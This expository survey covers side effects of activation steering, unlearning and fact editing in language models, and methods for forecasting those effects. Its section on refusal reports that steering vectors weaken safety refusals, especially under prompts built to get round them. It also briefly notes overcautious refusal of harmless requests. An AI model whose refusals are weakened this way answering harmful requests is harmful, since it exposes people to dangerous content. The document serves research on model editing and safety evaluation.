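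They then kept the model's activations from falling below about the assistant's typical value on the axis, which they call activation capping. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. The model also stopped encouraging the delusions when they replayed that conversation. The researchers chose the best of many combinations of layers and limits by its scores on these same tests, so the figures are probably a little optimistic. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, settings often failed when the questions changed.

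A limit helps only if it is set correctly for the text being processed. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal activations lie below the English floor, the software will keep pushing them up even when nothing is wrong. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported a similar problem with a method that steers only text falling on the wrong side of a boundary. In Llama 3.3 70B, much neutral text fell on the dishonest side, so the method steered it too, and MMLU accuracy dropped by 16 points. When the target was compassion, the same method reduced the model's abilities only slightly.

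Editors can also limit how strongly and when they steer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces the strength when an activation already fits the desired behaviour, and switches steering off for prompts unlike any in a reference set. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steers only at the start of the answer. In OLMo 3 7B, this kept most of the gain in refusing harmful requests and preserved more general ability than steering throughout. Once the model has written "Sorry", it tends to continue with a refusal without further steering.

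### Models that recover in mid-answer

Some models partly undo steering while it is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things while steering them with a feature for an unrelated subject. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable explanation of probability. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to optics.

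Such recoveries are rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its steered answers and improved in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models improved in under 1 per cent. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 unsteered answers. Recovery was most common at moderate steering strengths, since weak steering left little to correct and strong steering produced repetitive text. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised its rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent.

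The model may restart because it reads what it has written, without detecting the vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself at least as often as the steered one did. But the presence of good text explained only about half of the improvement after a restart, so something else also seems to help the model stay on topic. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter.

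*Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to report when they were being steered, and the best detected 95.5 per cent of unfamiliar concepts. On a test of factual questions, these models were 4 to 25 points more susceptible to steering than before this training. Detecting steering therefore does not make a model resist it or protect the model from its side effects. Where resistance does occur, it would oppose helpful steering as readily as harmful steering.

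### Refusal as a defence

The optimality challenge is to explain why, if an edit improves a model, training didn't already produce the same change. For many steered traits, such as politeness or brevity, the explanation is value discordance, meaning that the editor wants something training didn't reward. This explanation doesn't work if assistant training also rewarded the trait. If the steering vector also weakens refusal, the editor needs a separate explanation for that change, because nobody asked for it.

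Refusal looks like a defence that developers trained into the model on purpose, although it sometimes leads models to refuse harmless requests. Its benefit appears mainly under attack. In Li and Kasneci's study, when the original steering vectors were applied at a strength of 1.5, Qwen2.5-14B answered 5.2 percentage points more of the plainly worded harmful requests. With one kind of prompt designed to get round refusals, the increase was 47.7 points. A developer who tests a steered model only on ordinary requests could therefore miss most of the damage.

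Weakening the defence can still be reasonable, for example in a model that helps vetted staff analyse dangerous software, where the tradeoff differs from that of a public chatbot. A developer who only wants shorter answers has no such justification, and should correct the vector or put the request in the prompt.

Steering has an adjustable strength, unlike a single fact edit, but lowering it protects a model's abilities much more efficiently than its refusals. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the loss of accuracy grew roughly with the square of the strength at first, so halving the strength would cut that loss to about a quarter. The loss of refusal can be closer to proportional. With another kind of prompt, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-14B answered rose by 8.9, 21.4 and 33.0 points at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and fell when the model was steered the opposite way. Halving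 the strength from 1 would therefore remove a little over half of the increase, along with perhaps half of the intended effect.

Steering is also easy to reverse if someone is watching for side effects, but switching off the vector does not undo harmful answers the model has already given.

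## Predicting side effects before an edit is made

Side effects can be hard to foresee. For example, nothing about a steering vector for shorter answers suggests that it would lead Qwen2.5-7B to answer harmful requests more often. If editors could reliably predict such effects, they could choose a different edit, or at least know which abilities to test afterwards. Researchers have tried to predict side effects for steering, unlearning and fact edits.

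### Measuring what steering changes

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues first measured the side effects they wanted to predict. They listed 67 behaviours, from using analogies to detecting harmful intent, and measured how steering one changed the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded the results for each model in a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they measured. A behaviour got a row only if its steering vector reliably changed that behaviour, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

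The 96 test prompts included vague requests ("Book me a flight"), broken code and complaints from angry customers, so that each behaviour had a chance to appear. For every vector and prompt, the researchers generated four answers at each of five strengths, all of which kept the text coherent. Another language model scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

They then fitted a straight line to the scores on each prompt. If $s_{jp}$ is the score for behaviour $j$ on prompt $p$ while they steered behaviour $i$ at strength $\alpha$, the line's slope and the matrix entry are

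$$\hat\beta_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s_{jp}}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p} \hat\beta_{ijp}$$

where the first two sums run over all twenty answers. For example, if the score for giving examples rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4 as the strength goes from −2 to 2, the slope is 0.1 and the total change is 0.4 points.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the entries were statistically significant, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007 points. However, that check covered only six cases, and Korznikov and colleagues found in their earlier audit that random vectors can weaken refusal.

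A single pattern explains about 64 per cent of the variance in each matrix. It ranges from terse answers to ones in which the model takes initiative, gives examples and explains at length. Differences in response length account for at most 19 per cent of the measured effects. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explains only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance, so steering seems to make these behaviours vary together more than they do in ordinary text.

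Checking whether a vector makes the model more or less talkative is still not enough to predict its side effects. About half of the significant side effects are due more to other patterns, including most of the effect on safety behaviours in the Gemma models.

### Why similar vectors can have different side effects

Researchers often predict side effects from the cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which is their dot product after scaling both to length 1. This number is the same whichever behaviour the editor steers, but the side effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent.

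A symmetric score makes the same prediction for steering A's effect on B and steering B's effect on A, so it gets at least one sign wrong when the two effects have opposite signs. Suppose steering A raises B by 0.4 points and steering B lowers A by 0.2. The score's best prediction is the average, 0.1, which is off by 0.3 in each direction.

Cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variance for behaviours that Ong and colleagues held out. The best of several variants, which first corrects for the directions in which ordinary activations vary most, reached 23 per cent. Even that figure is inflated, because the researchers picked the best variant for each model after seeing the results.

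Asymmetry explains only part of this failure. The part of the matrix that changes sign when the two behaviours swap places accounts for 35 to 41 per cent of the matrix's total squared size, or somewhat more excluding each behaviour's effect on itself. Even the best possible symmetric score could therefore have explained only about half of the variance, but cosine similarity explained less than half as much.

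Overlap with the refusal direction also failed to predict changes in refusal. This seems to contradict the safety audit by Li and colleagues, who found a very strong link between the two in five of six models. But the audit used prompts designed to get round refusals, while the cross-effect study used borderline requests without such attacks. The studies also used different vectors and mostly different models, so someone editing a model can't assume the link will hold in a new setting.

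### Forecasting from unsteered answers

Ong and colleagues then built a forecast that needs no steered answers:

1. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model, scored them on the 67 behaviours, and recorded the activations at the layer where steering would happen and at another layer four or five layers later.
2. For each behaviour $j$, they trained a linear probe $r_j$, a direction in the later layer that predicts the behaviour's score.
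3. They fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
4. To forecast the effect of steering behaviour $i$ with the vector $v_i$, they carried the vector forward with $W$ and measured how far the result points along the probe for $j$:

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

A positive result predicts that $j$ will increase, and a negative one that it will decrease.

This score can be asymmetric because it uses one direction to produce a behaviour and another to detect it. Suppose $W$ leaves vectors unchanged, the steering vectors are $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the probes are $r_A = (1, -1)$ and $r_B = (0.5, 1)$. Steering A then changes B by $v_A \cdot r_B = 0.5$, while steering B changes A by $v_B \cdot r_A = -0.2$. The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors is 0.6 regardless of which behaviour is steered.

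The table shows how well each method ranked the side effects of a steering vector without using data on that vector's effects. A score of 1 means the predicted ranking was perfect, and 0 means it was unrelated to the actual ranking.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Corrected cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probes without $W$ | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
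| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar vector already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full forecast beat the other methods that need no measured side effects, but it scored far below the limit. These scores leave out behaviours that the probes could not recognize reliably. With all 67 behaviours included, the forecast's scores fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. Replacing $W$ with the real change in activations clearly helped only in Gemma-3-12B, so most of the remaining error came from the probes.

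The forecast got the sign right for 68, 78 and 71 per cent of the side effects in its top tenth by predicted size in the three models, while always guessing the more common sign was right for 50 to 58 per cent. Plain cosine similarity was right for 66, 75 and 67 per cent of its own top tenth, and the difference from the forecast was not statistically significant in any model. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and can cover behaviours that have no working steering vector.

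It is also poor at finding the largest side effects. When it flagged a tenth of the possible effects, it found only about a fifth of the largest tenth. It got the sign right for at least 90 per cent of those it found. A behaviour's average sensitivity to steering predicted size better, explaining 34 to 49 per cent of the variation by itself. An editor has to measure side effects for one set of vectors to learn that average, but can then reuse it for the next set.

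All of these results depend on one language model's scores. A second model agreed closely with it on a sample. But when one of the researchers rated answers without seeing the first model's scores, the researcher's rankings matched that model's well enough to meet the study's standard for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

### How damage from unlearning spreads

*PreUnlearn* (June 2026) addresses a similar question about unlearning. The researchers sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. They then measured how much the model's perplexity rose on the forget set, on other passages about the same subject, and on passages about different subjects.

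On average, the damage decreased with distance from the forget set but extended to other subjects. After gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity was 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on the same subject and 2.4 times on other subjects. NPO and UNDIAL did much less damage, but it was still greatest on the forget set and least on other subjects.

A multiple-choice test on the Llama models showed a smaller difference between near and distant subjects. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects. So when gradient ascent has no retain term, testing only neighbouring facts could miss damage that is almost as large on other subjects.

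To predict the damage, the researchers defined a ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}_f$ is the perplexity on the forget set and $\mathrm{PPL}_e$ the perplexity on the passages at risk. Since the logarithm of perplexity is the loss, $\rho$ is the rise in loss on those passages for each unit of forgetting. With the Llama averages above, it is about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects.

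They trained ordinary regression models to predict $\rho$ from 80 features of the texts, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary, and how closely the passages resemble one another. The most useful features compared the two sets of passages. The strongest predictor was the distance between the sets' average embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning from a separate small model. The further apart the averages were, the less damage there was.

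The best regression model for each combination of language model and unlearning method explained 53 to 87 per cent of the variation in $\rho$ when the researchers left out one subject at a time, and 58 to 89 per cent on a tenth subject they had kept aside. But an editor would have to choose a regression model in advance. For gradient ascent on Qwen, one regression model explained 87 per cent in the first test but only 26 per cent in the second, while a simpler linear model explained 79 and 75 per cent. Part of the accuracy presumably comes from distinguishing the same subject from distant ones, which an editor could do without a forecast.

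The evidence on ranking is less clear. The study's text reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both language models, but a table gives 0.59 for Llama in what seems to be the same test. The study also didn't cover RMU. The damage from RMU can depend on a single word in the prompt and might not follow distances between whole passages.

Other studies also link side effects to distance from the edited data. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) found that unlearning in image classifiers harmed performance on examples near the forget set. Retraining without the forget set would have preserved that performance, so the missing data can't explain the loss. *What Should LLMs Forget* tries to reduce this harm by including nearby examples more often in the retain set.

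*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) tries to identify in advance when damage is unavoidable. It derives a condition under which no small step can forget enough without harming the retain set. In the extreme case, the retain set and the forget set are identical. The condition is more likely to hold when more forgetting is required. It applies to only one step at a time, so it can't be used to predict how a long unlearning run will end.

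### Which facts survive unlearning

A forecast can also predict which facts a model will still reveal. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, first posted in October 2025, describes the knowledge in the Harry Potter books as a network that links characters, places and events mentioned together. A second network covers US senators. Each question gets an entanglement score

$$\sum_{n} \mathrm{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n)}$$

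where $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is how often the question names $n$, and $\mathrm{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest central figure. A question that names Harry once and a character two links away once scores $1 + 0.85^2$, or about 1.72.

The researchers used this score to predict whether four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters would recall the facts. Their best predictor had an AUC of 0.834, meaning it gave a recalled answer a higher probability than an unrecalled one about 83 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. When they trained a simpler predictor on one subject and tested it on the other, the AUC fell to 0.69 in one direction and 0.65 in the other.

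The entanglement score accounts for only part of the predictor's performance. The predictor also used the unlearning method, the model's size, the subject and the style of the question, and a third of its examples came from models before any unlearning, which recalled more. The entanglement score by itself had an AUC of about 0.51, partly because its link with recall reverses after gradient ascent.

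The researchers also rewrote questions to name more or fewer people and events, and recall changed in the direction they expected. They take this as evidence that entanglement causes the difference. But a rewritten question may contain useful hints. The language models that graded the answers were also given only the response, so a tested model that repeated true details from the question could have been credited with recalling them.

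### Gradients and surprise in fact edits

A natural predictor of whether editing one fact will affect another is how similarly the two facts depend on the weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) with the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two answers' probabilities. If the gradients are $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, their similarity is 0.96, and a small step along the first gradient raises both probabilities. If the second gradient is instead $(4, -3)$, the similarity is zero, and the same step leaves the second probability almost unchanged.

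Experiments on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, using ROME and MEMIT, tested whether gradient similarity predicts an edit's side effects. For facts that should change after an edit, the correlation between gradient similarity and successful updating reached 0.85. The results formed two clusters, probably of successful and failed edits, so the correlation may partly reflect that division. For facts that should stay the same, gradient similarity had no significant correlation with the change in probability. Gradient similarity may therefore help predict whether an edit will also update the facts it implies, but it did not predict unwanted changes to other facts.

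It does help explain why edited models often ignore the word "not", since the gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar.

A check that takes less compute is to compare keys at the layer the editor plans to change. In the Eiffel Tower and Louvre example, the overlap between keys determined exactly how far the edit spread within the layer. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that in GPT-J, a second MEMIT edit to the same subject, with an almost identical key, often undid the first. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds that overlap can help when both facts should change in compatible ways, so an editor also needs to compare the values the two facts should end up with.

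The new fact itself may be a better predictor of side effects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. One text said that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion, and a model trained on it also used "vermilion" for polluted water, sand and human skin.

The best predictor of this spillover was the probability the model assigned to the key word before training. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, the word tended to spread to unrelated sentences, and above that level it hardly spread. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, probably because a surprising word needs a larger change. Raising a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 shifts its log-odds about twice as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.9. Sun and colleagues used ordinary training,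 so the threshold may be different for ROME.

### Knowledge that breaks whatever the edit

Some knowledge seems fragile whatever the editor changes. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected single errors in small language models and tried to forecast which earlier answers would become wrong. These could be hard to guess. For example, correcting one model's answer to a question about public relations made it label two duplicate questions about losing weight as different.

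Their best forecasting method used a learned measure of similarity between examples. On one model it achieved 67.2 out of 100, on a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 55.8 for flagging the examples that earlier corrections had often damaged. On three-billion-parameter models the gap was smaller, at 43.0 against 41.4 in one test. After a series of corrections, the first model lost 9.3 per cent of its accuracy on earlier examples without retraining, 5.8 per cent when it was also retrained on random earlier examples, and 1.6 per cent when it was retrained on the examples the forecast had flagged.

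*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) reports a similar pattern in larger models. Jin and Ren trained OLMo models separately on each of 85 tasks and measured how much worse the models then performed on about 140,000 documents. Multiplying a fragility score for each document by a strength score for each task explained more than half of the variation in this damage. Similarity between the task and the document, whether in wording, representations or gradients, had a correlation below 0.1 with the damage.

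This resembles the finding that a behaviour's own sensitivity best predicts the size of a steering side effect. A developer who edits the same model repeatedly may therefore predict side effects better from a record of past damage than by comparing each new edit with everything the model knows.

### What the forecasts need and what they miss

| Forecast | What the editor needs | What it misses | Largest model |
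|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a steering vector forward | Internal activations and about 2,000 scored answers | Most of the largest side effects | 12 billion |
| *PreUnlearn* | The texts, and results from earlier unlearning runs | Methods such as RMU | 8 billion |
| Entanglement score | A network of related names, and graded answers from unlearned models | Damage to knowledge meant to stay | 13 billion |
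| Gradient similarity | Gradients for both facts | Damage to facts that should stay the same | 7 billion |
| Probability of the key word | One run of the model on the new text | Which particular facts will suffer | PaLM 2 S |
| Record of past damage | Results from earlier training runs | Damage unlike any in the record | 13 billion |

None of the models whose size these studies give had more than 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the forecasts would work on a leading model. One result suggests that forecasting is harder in newer models. Jin and Ren found that simple patterns explained about 88 per cent or more of the damage in the older Pythia and MPT models, but only about 65 to 75 per cent in OLMo-7B and OLMo 2. Most of these forecasts also require the model's weights or activations, which outsiders can't get for most leading models.

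### Forecasts and the optimality challenge

The optimality challenge evaluates only the target of an edit. Forecasts of side effects mostly concern the particular vector or weight update that makes the change, so the two can disagree.

Suppose a little-known politician becomes prime minister after a model is trained. Updating the model passes the challenge as an altered tradeoff, because the correct answer has changed since training. But the model gives the new name a very low probability, and the results of Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on the fact could therefore make the name appear in unrelated answers. The change is worth making, but the editor should look for a safer way to make it, such as putting the fact in the prompt.

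A reassuring forecast can't replace the challenge either, because it covers only the behaviours that someone listed. If nobody can explain why assistant training made a model so wordy, its long answers may have a benefit that isn't on the list. Thinking about what training rewarded can suggest which behaviours to add.

An editor also can't tell from a forecast whether a side effect comes from the intended change or from the method used to make it. On the axis from terse to elaborate, for example, any method of shortening answers will probably remove some examples and explanations. To check, the editor could ask for shorter answers in the prompt and score the same behaviours. If the prompt removes as many examples as the vector does, the loss probably comes from brevity itself, and a better vector is unlikely to prevent it.
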